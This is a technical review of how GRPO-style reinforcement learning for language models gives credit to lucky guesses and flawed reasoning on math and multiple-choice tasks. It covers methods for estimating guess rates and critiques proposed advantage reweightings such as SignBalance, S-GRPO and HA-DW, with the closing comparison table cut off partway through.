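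Lucky guesses need not remove the incentive to abstain, because abstentions get a negative advantage only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with one right answer, ten wrong ones and five abstentions, the mean reward is −0.56, so the abstentions get a positive advantage. Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one right answer as penalizing abstention, but this isn't true of every such group.

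The threshold can also shift during training. *Honesty Is a Race* includes a test on grade-school mathematics with a small model that got 70.1% of its answers right before training, so the formula gives a break-even penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Based on the reported payoff ratios, the tested penalties on either side of the observed switch were roughly 3 and 9. The model kept answering in the single run at 3, although the formula predicts abstention there, and ended up abstaining on nearly every problem in both runs at 9. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that a model can keep answering above the initial break-even penalty because it improves during training, which raises the break-even point. They confirmed this with a control on logic problems but did not run the control for abstention.

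Those runs did not divide by the standard deviation. That division can change the threshold when there are three possible rewards. In a group of two with one guess and one abstention, it turns the advantages into +1 and −1 whatever the penalty, so guessing breaks even at a 50% chance of success whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9. On a single prompt, the distortion fades in large groups, but a trainer who wants the penalty to set a particular threshold has good reason to omit the division.

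## How many correct answers are guesses

The effect of lucky guesses on training depends on how common they are among the answers that earn credit. Nobody has counted them directly, because it is rarely clear from a model's text whether the model guessed. Researchers have instead measured things that should correlate with guessing: how easy the answers are to guess, how far a score exceeds chance, whether the written reasoning holds up, and whether the model would reach the same answer again. Their estimates range from under 2% to over 50% of correct answers, largely because the methods detect different things.

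### Answers that are easy to hit

Wang and colleagues sorted the reference answers in MATH-7.5K, a widely used training set of mathematics problems, by form. For each form, they estimated the guess rate of a policy that knows the form and picks uniformly among the possible answers.

| Form of the answer | Share of problems | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole number from −10 to 10 | 24.4% | 4.76% |
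| Other whole number from −100 to 100 | 23.0% | 0.50% |
| Simple fraction | 7.5% | 1.00% |
| Item from a short list | 0.6% | 20.00% |
| Percentage | 0.4% | 0.99% |
| Anything else (expressions, large numbers, lists) | 44.1% | about 0 |

A form counts as bounded if its guess rate is at least 0.5%. The forms in the first five rows qualify, and together they cover 55.95% of the problems. That share overstates how guessable the problems are, because the threshold is very low. The average guess rate, weighted by each form's share of the problems, is only about 1.5%.

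The 55.95% figure is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The guess rate for larger whole numbers is exactly at the threshold, so raising the threshold to 0.6% would cut the bounded share to 33%. The guess rate for fractions also looks too high. Wang and colleagues count about 100 fractions in lowest terms with numerator and denominator up to 20, but there are 470 when negative fractions are included and whole numbers are left out. That puts the guess rate near 0.2%, below the threshold. With both changes, about a quarter of the problems remain bounded, nearly all with answers between −10 and 10.

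Real guesses would not be uniform, and some answers are much more common than others. A policy that always answers "2" would be right on 2.69% of the problems, which beats the 1.5% average without using any information about the answer's form. The ten most common answers cover 20.6% of the problems. Wang and colleagues present this as the accuracy of a policy that picks one of the ten at random, but that policy would pick the right one only a tenth of the time on those problems, so its accuracy would be about 2%, slightly worse than always answering "2".

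The 20.6% matters more for a whole group, because a group gets several tries. If all 16 rollouts in a group guessed at random from the ten answers, at least one would be right on 81% of the covered problems, or about 17% of all problems, even though only 2% of the rollouts would be right.

The bounded share falls from 69.2% on the easiest of the set's five difficulty levels to 45.9% on the hardest. Wang and colleagues infer that spurious advantage is largest on easy problems, which a policy is most likely to solve early in training. But by their formula for the reasoning share, guesses make up more of the correct answers on problems the policy can rarely solve. With a guess rate of 4.76%, guesses are under 5% of correct answers if reasoning succeeds half the time and 70% if it succeeds 2% of the time.

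All of this comes from the answer key, without any model output. It measures the opportunity for guessing, but a policy may rarely or never guess.

### The share that chance would explain

For multiple-choice tests, Wang and colleagues estimated how many of a model's correct answers chance would explain. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, before they trained it. From its accuracy acc on a test with k options, they first work out the share s of questions that it answers by reasoning:

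s = (acc − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

They then divide the accuracy due to guessing by the total accuracy:

chance share = (1/k)(1 − s) / acc

This formula is their earlier split between reasoning and guessing, solved for the reasoning part. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems with five options, the model scores 31.89%, so the share of questions it answers by reasoning is s = (0.3189 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.149. The formula implies that it guesses on the other 85.1% and gets a fifth of them right. Correct guesses would then account for 17.0% of all questions, or 53.4% of the correct answers.

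| Test | Options | Accuracy | Answered by reasoning (s) | Chance share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 5 | 31.89% | 14.9% | 53.4% |
| MMLU-math | 4 | 52.54% | 36.7% | 30.1% |
| SAT-Math | 4 | 59.38% | 45.8% | 22.8% |

The formula assumes that the model either reasons to the right answer or picks uniformly among all the options. It uses only the score, so any model with 31.89% on AQuA gets a chance share of 53.4%. A model that reasoned on every question and made many mistakes could get that score without guessing once. A model that always ruled out two wrong options and picked at random from the other three would score about 33%, and all of its correct answers would depend partly on luck. The estimate is also subject to sampling error. The SAT-Math scores that Wang and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests a test of only 64 questions. Shifting the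 score by one standard error either way changes the chance share from 22.8% to about 18% or 29%.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on MATH and used these multiple-choice tests only for evaluation. The tests therefore can't have supplied the advantage formula with partly random groups in their experiments, although Wang and colleagues conclude that this happens from the start of training. The percentages indicate what might happen if someone trained this model on similar questions.

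For open mathematics, they set the chance share at zero. The same model scores 48.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems from the MATH collection. If the average guess rate of 1.5% held across that test, guesses would make up just under 2% of the model's correct answers, though probably more on the hardest problems.

### Reasoning graded by another model

Reading the reasoning should come closer to detecting guesses. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check correct rollouts from three other models for unreliable reasoning, on problems from DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. It marked 20% to 40% of the correct rollouts as flawed. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct rollouts stayed near 30%, so the number of flawed correct rollouts grew about as fast as the number of sound ones.

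They also grouped problems by how often a model got them right. Flawed reasoning was most common among correct answers to problems with low success rates. This would be expected if rare successes are often accidental, but hard problems also offer more places to make a mistake. This pattern may also help explain the flat 30%. As a model improves, its solutions to easier problems could become sounder while it starts to get harder ones right, often through flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues attribute the flat share to training that rewards flawed and sound solutions equally.

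The estimate's accuracy depends on the judge's accuracy. Ding and colleagues tested several judges on solutions with right answers and known errors. In the table, precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
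| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.2% |

Many judges caught most real flaws but also flagged trivial things, such as an unsimplified fraction. If the true flawed share were 30% and these rates carried over, Qwen3-4B-Instruct would flag 42% and Qwen3-32B about 32%. This correction is rough because precision depends on how common flaws are in the material, but over-criticism alone probably doesn't explain Ding and colleagues' result.

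They also checked some answers by hand, from a 32-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary answer-only rewards. Flawed reasoning appeared in 4 of 20 correct answers on the 2024 AIME, 1 of 20 on the 2025 AIME, and 10 of 20 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The rates from their AI judge followed a similar pattern, at 15.5%, 10.9% and 45.7%. This is the most direct evidence that correct answers on multiple-choice questions more often lack sound reasoning. But the hand-checked samples are tiny, and GPQA-Diamond differs from the AIME in subject as well as format. The model had trained on mathematics, so weak science reasoning could explain part of the gap.

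An older human check gives lower figures for mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers took 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level, and read the solutions in which a 62-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer. The reasoning was incomplete or incorrect in 8% of these solutions overall and in 30% at the hardest level. The researchers also sampled 256 solutions per problem and examined cases where the majority answer was wrong but a single sample was right. About 30% of those single correct samples had bad reasoning. This supports the suspicion that rare successes are less trustworthy, although most of those inspected were sound.

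These percentages measure flawed positives, a much wider class than guesses. The prompt asks the judge for the earliest error, so the judge may flag a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. Ding and colleagues say that heavy reliance on self-correction could count as a flaw, but self-correction is nearly the opposite of guessing. A judge that looks only for false statements could also miss the most obvious guesses, rollouts that state an answer without any reasoning, because they contain no invalid step.

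Human graders use a different standard. The instructions in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tell annotators to flag missing essential steps and misunderstood concepts, but let them ignore slips that don't affect the answer. This is closer to a test for lucky guesses, although it would still flag a correct solution that skips too much. Sorting flaws by type would help more, because an audit could then count guesses separately from other mistakes. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaw types from 680 responses to 170 questions, and human experts then checked the responses and revised the list.

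### Counting only soundly reasoned successes

Wen and colleagues built a judge into the score itself. The usual score, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its reasoning (its "chain of thought", hence CoT) is also correct. If a model makes G attempts, C of them have the right answer and D have both the right answer and correct reasoning, then for a single problem

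Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the G − C wrong attempts) / (ways to choose K of all G)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K of the other G − D attempts) / (ways to choose K of all G)

Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are right but only 2 of those are soundly reasoned. With K = 4, Pass@K is 1 − 70/1820, or 96%, while CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. The difference matters most at large K, where even poor guessing succeeds. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

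*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set fraction of the attempts are correct. This excludes problems solved only by an occasional lucky guess and doesn't require a judge, but it would still count problems where a shortcut reliably gives the right answer.

Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, as their judge. It checked each solution three times, and they scored the results under three rules, which required one, two or all three checks to pass. If each check wrongly approved 20% of bad solutions and the errors were independent, only 0.8% of bad solutions would pass all three. With the same rate of wrong rejections, only 51% of good solutions would pass all three, which is why they report the looser rules too. Independence is doubtful, though, because the same model may repeat a mistake when it rereads the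 same text. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, but give no error rate comparable to Ding and colleagues' precision and recall.

In one of their examples of what such a judge can catch, the problem asks for the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). Before training, Qwen2.5-32B tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4, and gave that as the maximum. The answer is right, but nothing in the solution rules out a larger value, so this is close to a pure guess.

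Another case involves an AIME problem that asks for the chance that a randomly colored octagon can be rotated so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The correct numbers of colorings that work with two, three and four blue corners are 28, 56 and 22. The model used invalid arguments and got 20, 40 and 46, but these also add up to 106, so its final answer was right. This could be coincidence, but the problem dates from 2024 and may have been in the model's pretraining data, so the model could have been working towards an answer it had already seen. Although a judge can detect that the reasoning fails, it can't determine whether the model recalled the answer or reached it by luck.

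Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Pass@K, the original model catches up as K grows and sometimes overtakes the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stays ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The paper presents these results as curves, so the exact size of the lead is hard to determine. The gain is less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

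They then reran the training and reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME with a single attempt, short of the 50% reported for the original run. CoT-Pass@K on that exam improved within the first 20 training steps. On average, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning also rose throughout the run, both for questions the untrained model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and for those it had not. On the harder questions, though, the rate of correct answers rose faster than that share.

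This conflicts with the flat 30% that Ding and colleagues found, even though both groups trained on the DAPO problems. The groups used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the conflict. Wen and colleagues' result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that guessing declined. Their judge checks for omitted steps as well as errors, so a model that learned in training to write out more of its work would score better even if it guessed just as often.

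A deeper problem with grading the written reasoning is that it may have little to do with how the model chose its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by training models on the same tasks with and without written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had scored low both for its effect on the answer and for how well it supported the answer, models trained to answer directly did about 5 percentage points worse on average, compared with 18 points worse on the other tasks. A judge could approve the written reasoning even when the model would have given the same answer without it.

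### Sampling new endings

Another approach is to check whether the model would reach the same answer again. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models at NVIDIA this way, each with about 30 billion parameters. They collected rollouts on the DAPO problems, kept the first 90% of the reasoning in each, and had the model write new endings from there. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, only about 74% of the new endings were right on average. The share was higher for longer correct rollouts.

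The test can detect lucky guesses because a rollout that has worked out the answer by the cut should nearly always reach it again. On the factor problem, a rollout that has already divided 54,321 by 3 will almost always end in C, while one that has written a few aimless lines about digits and is about to guess at random will end in C a quarter of the time.

GRPO's standard loss gives more weight per token to short correct rollouts, which are the ones whose success is least repeatable. Qian and colleagues suspect that this also explains why rewarding short answers often lowers accuracy.

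A 74% success rate does not determine how many of the correct rollouts were guesses. If every rollout had either settled the answer or was about to guess with a 5% chance of success, about 27% of the rollouts would be guesses. If the guesses were between two candidates, the figure would be 52%. It could also be zero, if each rollout still had a final calculation that the model gets right 74% of the time. Qian and colleagues infer that at least 90% of the tokens in these rollouts are low quality, but an average success rate of 74% is compatible with most of the rollouts being entirely sound.

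They also found many wrong rollouts whose new endings were right, so training penalizes some good reasoning as well. If new endings vary as the original ones did, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose that 40 of 100 rollouts are right and 26% of their new endings fail. We would then expect about 10 right answers to turn wrong, so about 10 of the 60 wrong answers, or 17%, should turn right.

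The result depends on where the reasoning is cut. If none of it is kept, the new endings are fresh attempts, and their success rate measures the problem's difficulty. Qian and colleagues found the estimate too noisy to be useful when they kept less than half of the reasoning. When they kept 99%, the text often already contained the final answer, so the endings just repeated it. Some rollouts probably state their answer before the 90% mark too, and the test would then not detect any luck involved in reaching it.

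For the same reason, the test misses habitual shortcuts. If a model always picks the largest odd option on problems like the factor question, it will choose C in every new ending and appear perfectly reliable. A false argument that consistently leads to the right answer would also pass, as would an answer recalled from earlier training. Qian and colleagues think it highly likely that one of their two models had already trained heavily on the DAPO problems, so recall may have made some of its answers look better supported than they were.

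## Training runs that change the advantage formula

Changing the advantage formula adds almost no computation to a training step, unlike judging the reasoning or sampling new endings. Wang and colleagues propose a replacement formula called SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same weight no matter how many others in its group are correct.

### From GRPO to SignBalance

They reach the formula in three steps, and they also trained a model with each intermediate version.

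1. Compare each rollout only with others of its own class (correct or wrong), by subtracting the class's mean reward and dividing by the class's standard deviation.
2. Keep only the sign, so that a correct rollout gets +c and a wrong one gets −c. The constant c is 1 in the experiments.
3. Keep +c for correct rollouts, but give each wrong rollout −c(n+/n−). The correct and wrong rollouts in a group then have equal total weight.

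As printed, the formula in step 1 can't train anything, because it gives every rollout an advantage of zero. With only two reward values, each rollout's reward equals the mean reward of its class, correct or wrong. But the run with this version raised the model's MATH-500 score from 48.4% to 55.8%, so the code must have computed something else. The final formula does not depend on this step.

With c = 1, SignBalance equals the GRPO advantage multiplied by √(n+/n−):

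correct: √(n−/n+) × √(n+/n−) = 1

wrong: −√(n+/n−) × √(n+/n−) = −n+/n−

The extra factor is the same for every rollout in a group, so a lucky guess still gets the same credit as a derivation that reached the same answer. The factor changes only how much each prompt counts relative to the others. For groups of sixteen, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | SignBalance, correct | SignBalance, wrong |
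|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1 | −1 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1 | −3 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +1 | −15 |

Wang and colleagues' description of the new weight as independent of the group's composition holds only for correct rollouts. For wrong ones, the weight depends on composition more steeply than under GRPO. When fifteen of sixteen rollouts are marked correct, the one marked wrong gets an advantage of −15 instead of −3.87, and even the smaller penalty may be unwarranted. On open mathematics, where verifiers mostly err by rejecting right answers, the rollout could be a right answer with a unit attached. On multiple choice, it could be a sound derivation followed by the wrong letter, and every token of the valid working would get −15.

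The printed algorithm also leaves it unclear what happens when every rollout is right, because it divides by n−, which is then zero. The code might skip the group, as GRPO in effect does, or it might give all sixteen rollouts +1, since the undefined ratio applies only to wrong rollouts and there are none. Giving them all +1 would reinforce everything in the group, including any shortcuts. All-correct groups are common late in training. A policy that solves a prompt 95% of the time gets all sixteen rollouts right in 44% of groups.

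Shifting weight between prompts can still reduce the share of credit that goes to guesses. Suppose again that the policy can only guess on half of a set of four-option prompts and reasons its way to the answer half the time on the rest. In groups of sixteen, guesses get about 58% of the total weight on correct rollouts under GRPO and 43% under SignBalance. The reduction depends on the guess-only prompts having low success rates. In a set of open problems, many prompts with low success rates are simply hard, and SignBalance also reduces the weight on their rare sound solutions.

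### What each formula maximizes

The advantage formulas weight prompts of different difficulty differently. In the formula that Bay and Yearick derive for the update from one prompt, a multiplier scales the difference between the average directions for correct and wrong rollouts. Under GRPO, this multiplier is the group's standard deviation, √(n+n−)/G. Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, it is the standard deviation squared. Under SignBalance, it is √(n+n−)/G × √(n+/n−) = n+/G, the group's success rate. With one right answer in sixteen, the multiplier is 0.24 under GRPO and 0.06 under SignBalance. With fifteen right, it is still 0.24 under GRPO but rises to 0.94 under SignBalance.

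In large groups, n+/G is close to the policy's success rate p. The gradient ∇p is the direction in parameter space that raises p fastest. The average direction is ∇p/p for correct rollouts and −∇p/(1 − p) for wrong ones, so the difference is ∇p/[p(1 − p)]. Multiplying this difference by each method's multiplier gives the expected update, and integrating gives the objective that the update increases.

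| Formula | Multiplier | Expected update | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred (no division) | p(1 − p) | ∇p | p |
| GRPO | √(p(1 − p)) | ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) | 2 arcsin √p |
| SignBalance | p | ∇p/(1 − p) | −log(1 − p) |

Bay and Yearick give the first two objectives and credit the arcsine result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Wang and colleagues do not derive SignBalance's objective, but it follows from the same identity. All three objectives leave out clipping, the penalty for drift and the division by length. The next table shows how strongly each objective rewards a small increase in p.

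| Success rate p | Mean-centred | GRPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 4.6 | 20.0 |

GRPO gives equal weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails and prompts that it nearly always solves. SignBalance weights hard prompts similarly to the mean-centred formula and gives the most weight to prompts that are almost always solved. Its objective can be written as p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, p² the chance that two attempts both do, and so on, so it rewards consistency. If groups with only correct answers produce no update, the series ends after G − 1 terms for groups of G rollouts. For groups of sixteen, this lowers the weight on a prompt with a 95% success rate from 20 to 10.7.

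Blind guessing on a four-option prompt succeeds 25% of the time. At that success rate, SignBalance rewards improvement a third as strongly as it does at 75%, while GRPO rewards it equally at both. This fits Wang and colleagues' aim of giving chance successes less influence. But all three objectives depend only on the success rate, so a shortcut that is right 95% of the time counts as much as reasoning that is right equally often.

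### Results for SignBalance on mathematics

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH for up to 1,000 steps with each of several methods, then tested it on eight sets of problems. They class four of the tests as open and four as bounded. The table shows one open test, the four bounded ones and the average over all eight. (They also tested SignBalance on search agents, which raise separate questions.)

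| Training | MATH-500 | MMLU-math | SAT-Math | AQuA | AMC | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.40 | 52.54 | 59.38 | 31.89 | 6.02 | 33.02 |
| GRPO | 56.60 | 52.94 | 65.62 | 29.53 | 6.02 | 34.24 |
| DAPO | 55.40 | 55.88 | 71.88 | 36.22 | 7.23 | 36.27 |
| SignBalance | 53.60 | 54.14 | 71.88 | 35.43 | 10.84 | 36.61 |

SignBalance beat GRPO by an average of 4.5 points on the bounded tests and 0.2 points on the open ones, where a 3-point loss on MATH-500 offset gains elsewhere. At first sight, these results match what the theory predicts.

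But DAPO's result is hard to reconcile with their explanation. DAPO keeps GRPO's weights in any group with both right and wrong answers, so it gives a lone correct rollout the same weight of 3.87. Yet it achieved 94% of SignBalance's gain over GRPO on the bounded tests, so something other than the weight on rare successes can evidently produce most of that gain. Wang and colleagues say the runs differed only in how they constructed the advantage, so it is unclear how many of DAPO's other changes they used.

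The gain also comes from only a few questions. On SAT-Math, it is the difference between 42 and 46 right answers out of 64. The AMC scores are consistent with 5 and 9 right answers out of 83. Those eight questions account for 59% of SignBalance's lead in the overall average. AMC is also a doubtful example of a bounded test here, because the models were probably producing their own answers instead of choosing among options. The original exams offer five options, so random guessing would score 20%, but the models scored between 6% and 11%.

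The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in training) has a large effect on the AQuA results. For each run, Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on the same eight tests. GRPO's selected checkpoint scored 29.53% on AQuA, but their appendix reports that its last 30 checkpoints averaged 2.26 points above the untrained model, or 34.15%. SignBalance's selected checkpoint scored 5.9 points above GRPO's selected checkpoint, but only 1.3 points above GRPO's late average. They do not give SignBalance's average over its last 30 checkpoints, so an even comparison isn't possible.

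Wang and colleagues do show accuracy curves for AQuA, SAT-Math and MMLU-math in which SignBalance pulls ahead within about 100 steps and stays ahead. A single lucky checkpoint is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but a lucky run could, because all the checkpoints in a run share its history. They report no random seeds or repeated runs. Within the GRPO run alone, the standard deviation of scores across late checkpoints averaged 2.69 points on those three tests.

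#### What the intermediate versions add

The runs with the intermediate formulas give a rough idea of how much scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the objective. The sign-only version from step 2 averaged 35.09, and a variant with fixed advantages of +2.5 and −1 averaged 35.05. Adding the same number to every rollout's advantage has no effect on average, because equal pushes on everything the policy samples cancel out. Both versions therefore have the same objective, p, as the mean-centred formula, up to a constant factor. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, also has this objective and scored 34.75. Dr. GRPO, another mean-centred method, scored 34.23.

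These four runs differ in noise, step size and details such as the division by length, and their averages span 0.86 points. SignBalance's lead of 2.37 points over GRPO is much larger than that spread, but its lead of 0.34 over DAPO is smaller.

Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO's weight on a correct rollout depends on the counts of correct and wrong rollouts. The sign-only version, which removes that dependence, gained 0.85 points over GRPO on average and almost nothing on AQuA (29.92% against 29.53%). The remaining 1.52 points of the average gain came with the balancing step, which makes the penalty on wrong rollouts depend on the counts again.

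#### Whether the gain concerns guessing

Since almost none of the MATH training problems offer options, SignBalance can't have improved the multiple-choice scores by withholding credit from lucky letter guesses. Wang and colleagues' sample outputs suggest another explanation. In both of their comparisons, the GRPO-trained model derived the right result and then chose the wrong letter, so neither output is a lucky guess. They interpret this as a shortcut in letter selection that GRPO had reinforced, but training on problems with written answers could also weaken a small model's ability to match its result to a lettered option. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether reasoning improved.

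The larger run doesn't settle this. With Qwen2.5-3B-Base, the reported averages were 43.78 for SignBalance and 42.80 for GRPO, although GRPO's eight printed scores average 42.88. SignBalance scored higher on all eight tests, including MATH-500 (64.8% against 64.0%), so its earlier loss on that test did not recur. If spurious advantage were the cause, the gains should be largest where guessing is easiest. But this set of tests leaves out MMLU-math, SAT-Math and AQuA, and the gains of 0.5 to 1.7 points are spread across mostly open-answer problems.

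*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder shift toward easy prompts than SignBalance's. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with GRPO's advantages multiplied by 0.5/√(1 − p), where p is the group's success rate. In groups of sixteen, this raises the weight of a group with fifteen right answers relative to a group with one by a factor of about 4, compared with 15 for SignBalance. A matching run used 0.5/√p to favor hard prompts. On single attempts, the easy-focused run did marginally better on MATH and AMC23, and the hard-focused run did best on the harder 2025 AIME. During training, the easy-focused run produced right answers fastest at first, but the hard-focused run later overtook it. The best weighting therefore seems to depend on the test and the stage of training, even on problems where guessing rarely works.

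Yu and colleagues also varied the credit for right answers alone. Multiplying it by ten made the model's outputs less varied and did not improve accuracy. Dividing it by ten raised the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, but training tended to become unstable later on. Cutting the credit for all right answers would reduce the reward for lucky guesses and for sound reasoning by the same proportion.

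### Shrinking credit in lopsided groups

Shen, Shen and colleagues raised a similar concern a year before Wang and colleagues, in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025). They treat the reward as a measure of sound reasoning that can err in either direction. They add up how far one unsound right answer in a group of eight moves all eight advantages from their proper values. By their formula, the total is 5.29 if that answer is the only right one and 3.55 if it is one of four, a difference of about 50%, though they report 60%. One false success distorts the advantages more in a lopsided group like the first, although such a group has fewer right answers that could be false.

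Their method, S-GRPO, multiplies the advantages of the whole group by a weight w:

1. Assume that each mark is wrong with a fixed probability e, whether the reasoning is sound or not.
2. If a share r of the group is marked right, estimate the share with sound reasoning as t = (r − e)/(1 − 2e), limited to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Choose the w that brings the observed advantages closest to the true ones. The average squared gap is w² − 2wρ + 1, where ρ is the correlation between observed and true marks, so the best choice is w = ρ.
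4. Under the assumption in step 1, this gives w = (1 − 2e)√(t(1 − t))/√(r(1 − r)).

With two right answers out of eight and e = 0.10, r is 0.25 and t is 0.1875, so w is 0.72 and each right answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1.25. With one right answer, w is 0.42 and the advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.11. If e is 0.15, a lone right answer gets no credit, because errors alone would produce more than one right answer on average. The same applies to a group with a single wrong answer.

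Unlike SignBalance, S-GRPO reduces the weight at both extremes, but it can't distinguish a guess from a derivation within a group. Its error model also fits guessing poorly because it treats two errors as equally likely when they aren't. On a four-option question, a guess is right a quarter of the time, while a sound derivation rarely leads to a wrong answer. Even with e = 0.20, the weight for a group of sixteen falls to zero only when three or fewer answers are right, or thirteen or more. Blind guessing gets at least four right in about 60% of groups, and those would still produce updates. On open-ended problems, where guesses rarely succeed (about 1.5% of the time on average on MATH), an e of 0.15 would instead discard many rare sound solutions as noise. Shen and colleagues mean e to cover all kinds of flawed reasoning, but using one rate for every prompt is still a strong assumption.

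They trained three models on 8,500 of the harder MATH problems, with groups of eight, and averaged accuracy over four open mathematics tests.

| Model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | S-GRPO | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 8.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base | 51.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 0.10 |

The S-GRPO experiments used the same settings for GRPO and S-GRPO, but the Dr. GRPO scores for the 3B and 7B models come from its original paper. Each score from the new runs is an average over the three best checkpoints, and the reported spread of 0.3 to 1.3 points is across those checkpoints, not across repeated runs. For the 1.5B and 7B models, the values of e are the ones that scored best of several tried, so S-GRPO had an extra opportunity to fit the tests.

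Another experiment flipped rewards at random. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO made no meaningful progress in 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving. The analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts slower learning at 20%, not a permanent halt, because the verifier would still accept good solutions 60 percentage points more often than bad ones. A run of 100 steps may be too short to distinguish slow learning from a halt. The experiment also favors S-GRPO, because random flips match its assumptions exactly.

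Like Wang and colleagues' sample outputs, Shen and colleagues' do not show lucky guesses. On one polynomial problem, the GRPO-trained model used a meaningless formula and got a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because nonsense had sometimes led to right answers in training, but they present no such case. In the main text, they give the S-GRPO output's answer as 5767/63 and call it incorrect, but in the appendix they give it as 3/56, which is correct.

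### The opposite correction

Yang and colleagues argue that right answers to hard prompts get too little weight, not too much. They study the mean-centred advantage, which is the reward minus the group's success rate, and ask how it differs from the reward minus the policy's true success rate p. Averaged over all groups, there is no error. But groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong produce no update, and among the remaining groups the average success rate is

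(p − p^G) / [1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G]

If a prompt's true success rate p is 10% and the group size is eight, the average success rate in the groups that produce updates is 17.6%. These groups therefore make a hard prompt look easier than it is, and the average advantage in them is too low. For prompts with p above one half, the average advantage is too high.

For right answers to hard prompts, the underweighting turns out to be mostly harmless. Yang and colleagues' own formula for the average advantage of a right answer in a mixed group is

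(G − 1)(1 − p) / [G(1 − p^(G−1))]

When p is small, this is almost exactly (G − 1)/G times the target value of 1 − p. With groups of eight, the advantage of a right answer is 12.5% too low on a prompt with a 5% success rate, and about 12% too low at 50%. The shortfall arises because GRPO includes each rollout's own reward in the average it subtracts. Bay and Yearick show that this scales all mean-centred advantages by the same constant, so a slightly higher learning rate would offset it. It therefore barely disadvantages hard prompts relative to medium-difficulty ones. The cap of √(G − 1) on GRPO's weight for a lone right answer is a separate effect.

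Yang and colleagues' direct check also gave mixed results. They took 50 MATH prompts on which Qwen3-4B-Base had got one answer right out of eight, then sampled 128 new answers for each. On 24 of the prompts, fewer than 16 of the new answers were right, so the first eight answers had overstated the model's success rate. The same was true of 15 of 50 prompts from the DAPO set.

Their remedy, HA-DW, compares each group's success rate with a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. If the group's rate is lower, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of right answers by λ·exp(d) and those of wrong answers by λ·exp(−d), where d is the size of the gap and λ is a constant. If the group's rate is higher, it swaps the two multipliers. For a group with one right answer out of eight, a running estimate of 50% and λ = 1.3, the right answer's advantage rises from 2.65 to 5.00.

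The three methods therefore treat the same answer very differently. The table uses groups of eight and those settings for HA-DW. It also gives each paper's reported change in average accuracy relative to GRPO. The papers used different sets of tests, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

| Method | Advantage of a lone right answer | Advantage of a lone wrong answer | Change from GRPO, in points |
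|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −2.65 | |
| SignBalance | +1 | −7 | +2.4 (0.5B), +1.0 (3B) |
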